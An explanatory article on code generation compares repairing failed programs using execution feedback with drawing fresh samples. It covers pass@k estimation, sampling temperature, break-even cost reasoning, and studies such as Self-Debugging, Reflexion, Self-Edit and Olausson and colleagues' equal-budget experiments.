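# Repairing failed programs or sampling new ones: how language models should use execution feedback

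## Two ways to respond to a failed test

Code generation is the use of language models to write computer programs. A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. The user gives the model a specification, which describes what the program should do and often includes a few sample inputs with their correct outputs. After the model writes a program, a test suite runs it on a set of inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones, which can show that the program is wrong without anyone reading the code.

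When a program fails, the user (or the software running the model) has to decide how to spend the rest of the budget. Repair, or self-repair, means showing the model its failed program, usually with the test output, and asking for a correction. Fresh resampling means sending the original prompt again for a new program, without mentioning the failure. Researchers still disagree about which uses the budget better. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that resampling did better at two of three model sizes, all of them small, while *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair did at least as well as resampling for three of four models.

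### One failing program, two prompts

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) breaks the repair loop into four stages. First, the model draws one or more programs from the specification. Second, an execution engine runs them against the tests, and the process stops if any program passes. Otherwise, the engine returns execution feedback, which can range from a verdict of "failed" to an error message, the expected and actual outputs, or a trace of the program's steps. Third, because raw error messages carry little information about causes, a model writes a short diagnosis of why the program failed. Fourth, the model writes a new program from the specification, the failed program, the error and the diagnosis. One reply can contain both the diagnosis and the new program.

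Their prompts include an example small enough to follow by hand. The task is to check that no two numbers in a list lie closer together than a given threshold. Here is a shortened version of the failing program, with new names:

```python
def all_far_apart(numbers, threshold):
    for a in numbers:
        for b in numbers:
            if abs(a - b) < threshold:
                return False
    return True
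```

The test output is short:

```
all_far_apart([1.0, 2.0, 3.0], 0.5)
expected True, got False
```

Both loops run over the whole list, so the program compares 1.0 with itself, finds a distance of zero and returns False. It will do so for every non-empty list and every positive threshold. The output gives the wrong answer and the right one, and leaves the cause for the model to work out. A repair prompt might read:

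```
Write a function all_far_apart(numbers, threshold) that returns
True when no two numbers in the list are closer than the threshold.

The program below fails a test.
[the program above]
For [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] and 0.5 it returned False. The answer is True.

Explain the fault briefly, then write a corrected program.
```

The resampling prompt is the original request and nothing else:

```
Write a function all_far_apart(numbers, threshold) that returns
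True when no two numbers in the list are closer than the threshold.
```

If the model diagnoses the bug correctly, it can repair the program by adding one condition that skips the comparison when both loops are at the same position in the list. A new sample might avoid the bug by starting the inner loop one position further along. Either method will probably work for a bug this simple, but the difference matters more for long programs. Repair keeps whatever the first program got right, which helps a lot if one line is wrong but may do more harm than good if the whole approach is wrong.

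### Visible and hidden tests

Suppose the model repairs the function by skipping pairs of equal values instead of equal positions. The new program passes the test above. It also passes the other example in the original prompt, a list that contains 2.8 and 3.0 with a threshold of 0.3. But given the list [1.0, 1.0] it returns True, although the two numbers coincide. Only a test with a repeated number would expose the fault. (The broken program passed that other example too, by luck, since the right answer there is False and it returns False for everything.)

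For this reason, many experiments separate visible tests, whose results the model may use while it works, from hidden tests, which are reserved for the final evaluation. Olausson and colleagues instead gave the repair loop the full test suite. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used a benchmark for coding agents (systems in which a model edits files and runs commands over many steps). They ran hidden tests after every request but did not tell the agent the results.

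Resampling also depends on tests, because they identify which samples work. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how much this matters on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Their fine-tuned model, Codex-S, produced at least one passing program among 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose one sample without running the tests, by taking the one with the highest average log-probability per token, the chosen program passed for 44.5% of the problems.

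### Temperature and independent samples

Resampling is pointless if the model writes the same program every time. The sampling temperature controls how much its programs vary. At each step a language model assigns a score to every possible next token, and the sampler picks token i with probability proportional to exp(z_i/τ), where z_i is the score and τ the temperature. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the first token's probability rises to about 0.99 at temperature 0.5 and drops to 0.75 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the top token, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes as greedy decoding. The same paper notes that above zero, two runs of one prompt may differ by a variable name or by an entire algorithm.

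In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how temperature affects success rates, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature 0, the chance of solving a question is either 1 or 0, since the output never changes. If the chance starts at 1, it falls steadily as the temperature rises. If it starts at 0, it rises to a single peak and then falls. For many easy questions that start at 0, the peak occurs at a temperature very close to zero, because a little randomness is enough to push the model off its one wrong answer.

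The best temperature also depends on how many samples the user draws. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for a single sample and 0.8 for 100. The best temperature is higher for a large batch because the batch gains from variety and needs only one success. Orly and colleagues found that a single temperature tuned to the number of samples recovers much of what an ideal mixture of temperatures would gain. So an experiment that compares repair with resampling at a badly chosen temperature may put one method at a disadvantage. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* ran repair at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8, and acknowledges that its comparison therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of temperature.

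For a given task and fixed settings, fresh samples are independent, so one failure doesn't change the next sample's chance of passing. But to an observer who doesn't know how hard the task is, a failure is still evidence that it is hard. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for agents, explicitly treats attempts as independent given the task. This condition matters because success rates vary between tasks. In one setting, the model labelled Sol passed 8 of 25 tasks on all eight attempts, 5 on none, and the other 12 on some. That split would be very unlikely if every task had the same success rate.

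### Measuring repeated attempts with pass@k

The usual measure for resampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independently sampled programs passes the tests. If a single sample passes a task's tests with probability p, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k. A benchmark score averages pass@k over tasks.

Nobody knows p exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore generate n samples for each task, with n at least as large as k, count the c that pass, and compute

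pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k that contain no passing program. Say 3 of 10 samples pass and k is 2. There are 45 possible pairs, and 21 of them consist of two failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or 0.533. A more obvious method would take the observed rate of 0.3 and compute 1 − 0.7², which is 0.51. That shortcut is biased. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downward, so errors in the estimate of p pull the average result below the true value, whereas the formula with binomial coefficients is right on average.

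pass@k assumes that something can recognise a success, and it counts only programs. A repair also uses up a program, and may use a different number of tokens, so a comparison at equal budget has to name its unit.

### Why each further sample buys less

Tasks vary greatly in difficulty, even within one benchmark. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that their 12-billion-parameter model solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. On a benchmark of just these three, pass@1 would be 0.36 and pass@10 would be 0.63. Ten more samples would raise the score only to 0.69. The first problem is usually solved almost immediately and the second soon after, so nearly all later samples go to the third, which needs 200 on average.

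*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known large-scale demonstration of repeated sampling, with up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt, about 30% with five and 56% with 250. The first four extra attempts added more than 3 percentage points each on average, and the next 245 added about a tenth of a point each. The share of problems solved often grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of samples by about the same factor. The model made each attempt without seeing the others. Brown and colleagues left execution feedback to future work, and expected it to make each attempt use more computation and be more likely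 to succeed.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the shape of such curves. On a single problem with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average over problems can shrink far more slowly if enough of them have a success rate near zero. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k samples would be 1/(k + 1), so each halving would take roughly twice as many samples. Their data came from mathematics problems and from attempts to break models' safety training, but the argument isn't specific to either.

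Current coding agents show the same pattern. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code from the one before, and ran every chain eight times. GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2% of the chains per attempt and 63.9% at least once in eight attempts. If every chain had been equally hard for it, eight independent attempts would have completed over 99% at least once. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 16% of the chains.

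### When a repair is the better buy

Let r be the chance that a repair passes and a its cost, and let s be the chance that the next fresh sample passes and b its cost. Suppose the user is willing to pay for both if necessary and only has to choose the order. Trying the repair first costs a for certain, plus b if the repair fails, for an expected a + (1 − r)b. The reverse order costs b + (1 − s)a. The repair should go first when its total is lower, and after cancelling the common terms this gives

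r/a > s/b.

The better choice is whichever has the higher chance of success per unit of resources used. Geiger and Barnett proved this rule in 1991, in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, for a digger who looks for treasure at several sites. Their proof uses the same exchange of two neighbouring steps. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* reaches a similar result for an object hidden in one of several boxes.

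The estimated chances of success for a repair and for a fresh sample should both account for the failures so far. Suppose a fresh sample solves half the tasks with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.05, and the user cannot tell the two kinds apart. The first sample succeeds with probability 0.425, the average of the two. If it fails, the task is probably hard, because easy tasks that fail make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of all tasks, while hard tasks that fail make up 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The second sample therefore succeeds with probability (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.475 × 0.05) / 0.575, or about 0.18. The table continues the calculation and adds the success rate that a repair must exceed if it takes as much compute as 1.5 fresh samples.

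| Failed samples so far | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Chance for next fresh sample | Repair must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.425 | (nothing to repair) |
| 1 | 83% | 0.18 | 27% |
| 2 | 96% | 0.08 | 12% |
| 3 | 99% | 0.06 | 9% |

Someone who kept using the initial average of 0.425 would require the first repair to succeed 64% of the time, more than twice the correct figure.

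Repair also succeeds less often on hard tasks, so the falling threshold does not by itself make repair the better choice. Olausson and colleagues found that 28.8% of GPT-4's repairs passed on introductory problems from the APPS benchmark and about 9% on interview and competition problems. Suppose that in the workload above a repair succeeds 60% of the time on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. After one failure, its average chance of success is 19%, well below the required 27%. After two failures it is 12%, almost exactly at the threshold. After three it is 10%, which is above the threshold, so repair becomes the better choice. A repair success rate is therefore of little use without the rate at which fresh samples would have solved the same failed tasks.

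The cost ratio of 1.5 is also an assumption. A repair prompt is longer than a prompt for a new sample, and a written diagnosis adds output tokens. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found that asking a 7-billion-parameter model to reflect on its failure used 2.5 times as many output tokens as resampling. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, repair used fewer tokens than resampling for every model. Part of that saving may come from the design, which compared up to five sequential repairs with five independent samples.

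When a hard spending limit leaves enough money for only one more repair or one more fresh sample, and the user has no use for any remainder, the user should choose the option more likely to succeed. After one failure in the example, a repair with a 20% chance of success would then be the right choice, even though it falls short of 27%.

The user can also give up. If a solved task is worth as much as ten fresh samples, another sample is worth drawing after one failure (0.18 × 10 = 1.8, which is more than 1) but not after two (0.08 × 10 = 0.8). *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to language models in the realistic case where the cost of a sample is known but the distribution of its quality has to be learned during sampling.

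### What a failed repair leaves behind

The break-even condition accounts for only the next step, but a failed repair can affect later ones, sometimes for the better. It may remove a crash that had concealed a wrong output, which makes a second repair much easier. The same problem faces Geiger and Barnett's digger, who may have to dig through a poor layer of soil to reach a rich one. In *Optimal Detection Search* (1975), Kadane and Simon worked out the search order that takes the least effort when some steps must precede others. Their solution compares whole blocks of steps rather than single steps, as the simple rule does.

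Suppose a first repair succeeds 10% of the time and, if it fails, a second succeeds 50% of the time, with each repair using as much compute as 1.5 samples. The first repair alone has a success probability of about 0.07 per sample's worth of compute, far below the 0.18 for a fresh sample after one failure. The two together succeed with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and use the compute of 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.85 samples on average. That is 0.19 per sample's worth of compute, slightly better than the fresh sample. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which real repairs of one program probably are not. A failed fresh sample also has some value, because it supplies another program to repair.

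A failed repair can also make things worse. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent whose failures stay in its context, the text it works from. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with probability p₁, so the chance of success within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)].

With p₀ at 0.4 and p₁ at 0.2, at least one of five attempts succeeds 75% of the time. If each attempt started clean, that figure would be 92%. One possible cause of a drop from p₀ to p₁ is anchoring, the tendency of a model shown a failed program to produce a near copy of it. Fresh resampling avoids the drop by discarding the failed program, but it also discards any useful information in the test output.

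## What the self-debugging and Reflexion studies measured

The case for repair began with a few papers from spring 2023. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) raised one model's accuracy at translating code from 80.4% to 92.5%. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%. In both comparisons, the repairing model could write several programs per task while the baseline wrote one, so the gains combine the effects of feedback and extra attempts.

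### Four forms of feedback

Self-Debugging involves no training. The model imitates a few worked examples of debugging in its prompt. In each turn it writes a program, may explain it, and then receives a message accepting or rejecting the program. After a rejection, the model writes another version, with the earlier ones still in the prompt. The loop stops at the first acceptance or after ten turns, though most successful runs finish within three.

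Chen, Lin and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback. Simple feedback is a one-sentence verdict. Unit-test feedback adds the failed test and the program's actual output or error. Explanation feedback adds the model's own line-by-line description of its code, much as programmers find bugs by explaining their code to a rubber duck. For trace feedback, the model describes what each line would do on a sample input. The model writes this trace without seeing any recorded intermediate values, so it provides no more evidence about the run than the explanation does.

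One of their examples shows how a test message can help. A C++ function finds the value of a digit by subtracting the character '0' from it, which works because C++ treats characters as numbers. The model copied the subtraction into Python, where it crashes. Simple feedback didn't lead to a fix, but unit-test feedback included the failing line and an error about subtracting one string from another, and the model then converted both characters to numbers before subtracting.

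### Gains over a single program

The experiments used three benchmarks. In Spider, the model writes a database query to answer a question, and no tests are supplied. In TransCoder, it translates 560 C++ functions into Python, with ten tests for each function. The model may see all ten, which are also used to score it. MBPP has 500 short Python problems with three tests each, one visible and two hidden.

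On Spider, the model has to judge its own query. It works out what the answer should look like, runs the query and explains it, then compares the two. For Codex (here OpenAI's code-davinci-002), starting from the best of 32 samples, explanation feedback raised accuracy from 81.3% to 84.1%, while simple feedback left it unchanged. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model StarCoder, starting from one query each, gained about one percentage point or less.

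The gains were larger where tests were available. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark and model | First program | One fresh retry | Repair, verdict only | Repair, test output | Repair, test output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4 | 84.5 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 |
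| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 72.6 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 |

The first column, the baseline for the headline gains, shows results for one program written at temperature 0. In the repair columns, the model can write up to ten more programs. In the "fresh retry" column, the model draws one new program whenever the first one fails. The researchers added this column when they revised the preprint for publication.

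The extra column matters because a comparison with a single attempt doesn't measure how often fresh samples would have solved the failed tasks. If fresh samples had solved as many as repair did, showing the model its failure would have added nothing, but the reported gain would be the same.

For Codex on TransCoder, one fresh retry solved 21% of the tasks that the first program failed. One turn of repair with test output and explanation solved about 61% of them, adding around 12 points to accuracy. Both methods used two programs per task, so roughly two thirds of the gain from repair exceeds what another attempt would provide. This is the paper's best evidence for repair, although the repairing model also wrote explanations, which the count of programs leaves out. Translation may suit repair unusually well, since over 30% of the successful fixes dealt with differences between the two languages,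 as in the digit example. An error message directly identifies such a mistake, which a fresh translation could easily repeat.

The MBPP results are less clear. GPT-3.5 reached 72.6% with one fresh retry and 72.2% with up to ten repairs based on test output. Repair had more attempts, but the retry baseline used all three tests to decide whether the first program had failed, while repair used only one. Repair with test output beat the retry by about four points for Codex and GPT-4, but a third or fourth fresh sample might have closed that gap.

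In the verdict-only column, Codex gained 8.9 of its 12.1 points on TransCoder and 6.8 of its 8.4 on MBPP without any description of what had gone wrong. GPT-4 on TransCoder is the exception, gaining only 3.6 of its 13.1 points. Even a bare verdict depends on running the tests, and it protects programs that already pass from unnecessary changes. When Codex had to judge its own MBPP programs without running them, verdict-only feedback lowered its score from 61.4% to 57.6%. Fresh resampling can also use a verdict to stop once a program passes.

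### The claim of a tenfold saving

Chen, Lin and colleagues also claim that Self-Debugging can match or beat baselines that sample more than ten times as many programs. Their clearest support comes from Spider, where Codex reached 80.8% by debugging a single query, while the baseline took 16 samples to reach 80.7%. Debugging from 8 samples gave 82.5%, compared with 81.3% for the baseline with 32 samples.

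These counts include only the initial programs. In one turn on Spider, the model also writes a summary of the question, an explanation of the query, a verdict and, if it rejects the query, a new one. In one published example, the explanation has about four times as many words as the query. A single turn produced nearly all of the gain, so repair may still have used fewer tokens than 16 samples, but the reduction was certainly far less than sixteenfold.

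The baseline also had to choose among its sampled queries without tests. It ran them all, dropped those that crashed and kept one with the most common result, so it discarded a correct query if a wrong result was more common. Unlike a pass@k curve, the baseline's slow rise from 77.5% with one query to 81.3% with 32 therefore reflects the limits of voting as well as sampling.

On the other two benchmarks, the baseline discarded programs that failed the visible tests before the vote, and repair had a smaller advantage. On TransCoder, debugging one program scored higher than taking 5 samples and nearly as high as taking 10. On MBPP, Codex scored at most 70.8% by debugging a single program, compared with 72.2% from ten samples without debugging. The paper also compares its MBPP results with LEVER, an earlier method that trains a model to choose among 100 Codex samples and scored 68.9%. But the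 ten-sample baseline also beats LEVER, so that comparison is not evidence for repair. Debugging the program chosen from the ten samples raised the score to 75.6%, but the baseline received no extra samples to match the added debugging.

### Reflexion and its self-written tests

Shinn and colleagues describe repair as learning by trial and error, using written notes instead of changes to the model's weights. In Reflexion, a language model called the actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a model writes a reflection, which is a short diagnosis of what went wrong and what to change. The reflection goes into a memory that the actor reads before its next attempt. For programming, the memory holds one reflection, and the actor also sees its previous program and the test results.

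For code, Reflexion checks each program with tests that the model writes itself. The model proposes tests with descriptions of what they check, and the software discards any with invalid syntax and keeps up to six of the rest. The loop ends when a program passes these tests or the attempts run out, and the final program is then scored on hidden tests. Shinn and colleagues report the result as pass@1 because the model submits only one program. However, the model may have written several programs before submitting one, while the baseline's pass@1 comes from a single sample.

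Reflexion raised the score on HumanEval by 10.9 points. On 40 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, it raised GPT-4's score from 7.5% to 15%, or from three problems to six. It also added 8 points on the Rust version of HumanEval and 4.5 points on the Rust version of MBPP. On the Python version of MBPP, however, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the MBPP result to the model's own tests, which let too many wrong programs through. Among programs that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, against 1.4% on HumanEval. This explains why Reflexion gained little, but it can't alone explain a loss. When a wrong first program passes, Reflexion submits it, but the baseline would have submitted it too. To fall below the baseline, Reflexion must either start from worse programs or turn correct ones into wrong ones. The second seems likely, because 59%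 of the programs that failed the self-written tests on MBPP were correct (40% on HumanEval). In those cases the model received a false bug report and a request to change working code. Shinn and colleagues consider these false alarms less harmful than letting wrong programs pass, since the model may notice that the test is at fault and keep its program.

Reflexion also tested its method with parts removed, on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 30 of them with one sample and 34 with full Reflexion. Without the tests it solved 26, because the loop could no longer stop at a correct program and the model kept editing, breaking some programs that had been correct. With the tests but no written reflection it solved 30, the same as with one sample.

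That last result is the closest thing to a control for extra attempts in Reflexion's coding experiments, and it suggests that repeated repair without a diagnosis didn't help here. But each retry still started from the failed program, so the experiment doesn't show what fresh samples would have achieved. The numbers are also small. Even if full Reflexion solved the original 30 problems plus four more, a split that one-sided would arise by chance one time in eight. Reflexion made no difference on HumanEval with a weaker model, starchat-beta, which scored 26% with and without it, averaged over eight runs.

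Shinn and colleagues did let the baseline retry in their experiments outside programming. In ALFWorld, a set of 134 text-based household tasks, the baseline agent could start again after a failed trial, but without a reflection. It stopped improving after six or seven trials, while Reflexion completed 130 tasks within 12 trials. On questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the baselines retried at temperature 0.7 and never solved a question that they had failed the first time. These experiments separate the effect of reflection from that of retrying much better than the coding experiments do. They are weak evidence about programming, though, because fresh samples there often solve tasks that earlier ones failed.

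### Self-Edit, a cheap trained editor

In *Self-Edit*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) used a separate, much smaller model to repair programs. Their editor has 110 million parameters, and they trained a version for each code-writing model on about 4,500 of that model's programs, paired with correct solutions. The editor reads the task, the program and the result of one example test, then writes one final program. Average pass@1 across nine models rose from 6.2% to 11.7% on a validation set from APPS, compared with a baseline that kept the unedited program and got no second attempt. For the largest model, text-davinci-002, editing raised pass@1 from 26.6% to 32.4%, while pass@5 without editing was 43.8%. The four extra samples therefore added 17.2 points, and because each adds less than the one before, the first of them would have added at least a quarter of that, or 4.3 points. The edit added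 5.8 points and took 3.7 seconds, compared with 8.4 for a new sample, so it may well have been the better choice, leaving aside the training it required. Much of the gain may not come from execution feedback. For the smallest model, an editor trained without test results still raised pass@1 from 4.8% to 9.4%, compared with 11.4% for the full version. On the harder APPS test set, though, most of the small improvement disappeared without test results.

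### Retries without feedback

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison that the Reflexion paper lacked, using a version of HumanEval with example tests for every problem. Their "retry" baseline calls the model up to five times at temperature 0, stopping when a program passes the example tests. Retrying can work because, in practice, a model's output varies a little even at temperature 0. Their "warming" baseline does the same but raises the temperature step by step from 0 to 0.5. Neither baseline shows the model its failed program or the test output.

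Kapoor and colleagues ran every method five times and found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best of the published agents, which included Reflexion. Reflexion cost over 50% more than warming. They knew of no earlier agent paper that had tested its method against baselines like warming on HumanEval. Their result suggests that much of Reflexion's gain came from having more attempts and a test to decide when to stop. It doesn't rule out a benefit from reflection, especially on harder problems, and they leave that question open. HumanEval is also poorly suited to detecting such a benefit, because strong models solve most of its problems on the first try.

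*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still repeats the original comparison of Reflexion's 91% with a 67% baseline, and concludes that written self-criticism can substitute for changes to a model's weights. Shinn and colleagues' own baseline was 80.1%, so more than half of that 24-point gap is unrelated to Reflexion.

Even methods that produce the same number of programs can use different amounts of compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gives the example of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Three rounds take seven model calls, so the fair comparison is with seven independent attempts. Olausson and colleagues brought this kind of equal-budget test to code repair in June 2023. An equal budget doesn't show whether the content of the feedback matters, so *Try Again, Don't Look Back* added a placebo control, a retry prompt that reports a failure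 but gives no useful information about it.

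## The first comparison at equal budget

When Olausson and colleagues gave repair and fresh resampling the same budget, the gains from repair were often modest, and in some settings repair did worse. The study has two versions, which measure the budget differently. The June 2023 preprint, *Demystifying GPT Self-Repair for Code Generation* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), counts the tokens the model wrote. The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, counts programs in its main results and tokens in an appendix.

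### Repair trees and their cost

The repair loop branches twice, once when the model draws several programs and again when it writes several repairs of each. Olausson and colleagues call the result a repair tree. The model draws n_p first programs from the specification. For each one that fails, it writes n_fr replies, each containing a diagnosis and a repaired program. The tree succeeds if any program in it passes. Here is a tree with two first programs and three repairs of each:

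```
specification
├── first program A
│   ├── diagnosis and repair A1
│   ├── diagnosis and repair A2
│   └── diagnosis and repair A3
└── first program B
    ├── diagnosis and repair B1
    ├── diagnosis and repair B2
    └── diagnosis and repair B3
```

The model never repairs a repair, so the results don't cover long debugging sessions.

A tree's budget is n_p + n_p·n_fr programs, which is 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 here, so its baseline is the pass rate of eight fresh samples. The budget excludes diagnoses but includes every program in the tree even if the first one passes, just as pass@8 includes all eight samples even if the first one passes.

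The experiments combined 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 first programs with 1, 3, 5 or 10 repairs of each. Generating many new trees for every combination would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers generated one large tree per task, with 50 first programs and 25 repairs of each failed one, and drew smaller trees from it. To estimate the pass rate for two first programs with three repairs each, for example, they picked two of the 50 programs at random, picked three repairs of each one that failed, and checked whether any program passed, repeating this 1,000 times. The baseline had at most 50 samples, so it can match only the 14 combinations that use 50 programs or fewer, including repairs.

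Every fresh sample and every repair used temperature 0.8, so a difference in temperature can't explain the results.

The comparison tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open model from Meta. The tasks were HumanEval and 300 problems from the harder APPS collection, of which 60 were introductory, 180 interview-level and 60 competition-level. The same tests produced the error messages and determined whether the final programs passed. This might favour repair, since only the repairing model is given an expected output. But each error message shows at most one failing input, and on a task with several tests, a repair that hard-codes that one answer would probably still fail.

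### Many first programs, few repairs

With the best combination, GPT-4's pass rate on APPS was 8% higher than with the same number of fresh samples. This gain is relative, so it would raise a baseline of 65% to about 70%. It is also the best of up to 14 results, so a user who had to choose the combination in advance should expect a somewhat smaller gain. GPT-3.5 gained little on APPS overall. On HumanEval, both GPT-3.5 and Code Llama gained from repair.

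Whether repair beat the baseline depended on the shape of the tree. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten first programs with one repair each achieved 1.05 times the baseline's pass rate, while two first programs with ten repairs each achieved 0.97 times. The two trees used nearly the same number of programs, 20 and 22. More generally, adding first programs kept improving the pass rate relative to the baseline, while adding repairs of each program improved it very little at large budgets and lowered it at small ones.

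Olausson and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the first programs. A larger set is more likely to include one that is close to a correct solution and needs only a small fix.

Part of the effect may have a simpler cause. The tree with ten first programs already contains ten fresh samples, so comparing it with 20 fresh samples amounts to comparing its ten repairs with the eleventh to twentieth samples. Those samples add little, because most tasks still unsolved by then are hard. The tree with two first programs has repairs in place of the third to twenty-second samples, which include some of the most productive ones. It could do worse even if a repair's chance of success didn't depend on the program it started from.

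But that chance depends strongly on the starting program. The paper's separate experiment on diagnosis used 20 APPS tasks, mostly introductory, with two failed GPT-4 programs for each. GPT-4 wrote two diagnoses of each program and 25 repairs from each diagnosis. A third of the 2,000 repairs passed, and most of those came from just 23 of the 80 diagnoses, each of which led to at least 23 passing repairs out of 25. Another 41 diagnoses led to none. For 16 of the 40 programs, all 50 repairs failed.

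Task difficulty explains some of this, since in five tasks no repair of either program succeeded. But in six other tasks, all 50 repairs of one program failed while some repairs of the other passed. In the clearest case, 36 of 50 repairs of one program passed and none of the other's did. A user who started from the second program could have used the whole budget on failed repairs, although another fresh sample might have been easy to repair.

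### Repair success and problem difficulty

The table shows the percentage of all sampled repairs that passed, when each model diagnosed and repaired its own programs.

| Tasks | Code Llama | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 2.8 | 13.7 | 28.8 |
| APPS, interview | 1.0 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| APPS, competition | 0.1 | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| APPS, all | 1.1 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 22.4 | 49.6 |

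Repairs passed less often on harder problems and with weaker models, though the columns aren't strictly comparable because a weaker model's failed programs may be harder to repair. But both GPT models gained more over the baseline from repair on harder problems. On competition problems, GPT-3.5's pass rate was up to 34% above the baseline, even though only 1.5% of its repairs passed. Fresh samples presumably passed even more rarely. A relative gain of that size can also be small in absolute terms. With 60 problems, for example, solving eight instead of six would be a gain of 33%.

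Code Llama shows the opposite trend, gaining less from repair on harder problems. The baseline pass rate doesn't predict the gain either. GPT-3.5 did about equally well with fresh samples on HumanEval and on introductory APPS problems, but repair helped it only on HumanEval.

Olausson and colleagues conjecture that a higher success rate at diagnosis and repair favours the repair loop, while a higher success rate at writing programs favours fresh resampling. A stronger model or an easier set of problems tends to raise both rates, so the advantage can shift either way. This agrees with the break-even rule r/a > s/b. GPT-4's repair success falls by a factor of 3.3 from introductory to competition problems, but repair still gains on resampling if the success rate of further fresh samples falls by more. Olausson and colleagues also suspect that ambiguous problem statements and uninformative tests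 affect the gain from repair, but leave these explanations to future work.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

For each repair in this study, the model is prompted to write an explanation of two or three sentences, then a complete program. To count the explanation's tokens, the preprint introduced pass@t, which gives a tree's expected pass rate at its expected number of tokens. By this measure, 25 first programs with one repair each raised GPT-4's pass rate on APPS from 65% to 71%. For GPT-3.5, no combination of first programs and repairs did better than fresh samples.

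The appendix of the final version adds two forms of pass@t in which the process can stop early. In batched pass@t, the model draws all its first programs at once and writes repairs only if every one of them fails. In sequential pass@t, it draws one program, tries repairs of that program one at a time, and draws another only when those run out. This is like debugging a program in a chat window for a while and then starting a new session. The main trends hold in both forms, but repair appears somewhat less useful in the sequential one, especially where the baseline is already high. This may be because sequential repair begins after a single failure, when a fresh sample still has a good chance of passing, while batched repair begins only after all the first programs have failed.

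A small example shows how repair can win by program count and lose by tokens. Suppose that on some hard task each fresh sample passes with probability 5% and each repair with probability 6%, all independently. Let a program take 150 output tokens. (The preprint equates 7,000 tokens with about 45 GPT-4 samples, or 156 tokens each.) Let a diagnosis take another 75. A tree with ten first programs and one repair of each fails only if all 20 programs fail, so it succeeds with probability

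1 − 0.95¹⁰ × 0.94¹⁰ = 0.68.

The probability that at least one of 20 fresh samples succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64, so repair does better when both methods produce the same number of programs. But the repair tree uses 10 × 150 + 10 × 225 = 3,750 output tokens. That is enough for 25 fresh samples, which would raise the probability of success from 0.64 to 0.72.

### Input tokens and money

A count of output tokens leaves out the prompt, which is usually longer for a repair than for a new sample. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that commercial providers charge less for input tokens than for output tokens because a model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel but writes its output one token at a time.

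*FEval-TTC* (2025), a protocol for comparing methods that use extra computation when answering, converts both kinds of token into dollars:

cost = (C_i × input tokens + C_o × output tokens) / 1,000,000,

where C_i and C_o are the prices of a million input and output tokens. The protocol assumes that a user can send a prompt once and receive many samples, and so pays for the input only once. This favours resampling, because all fresh samples share one prompt, while repairs of different programs each need their own.

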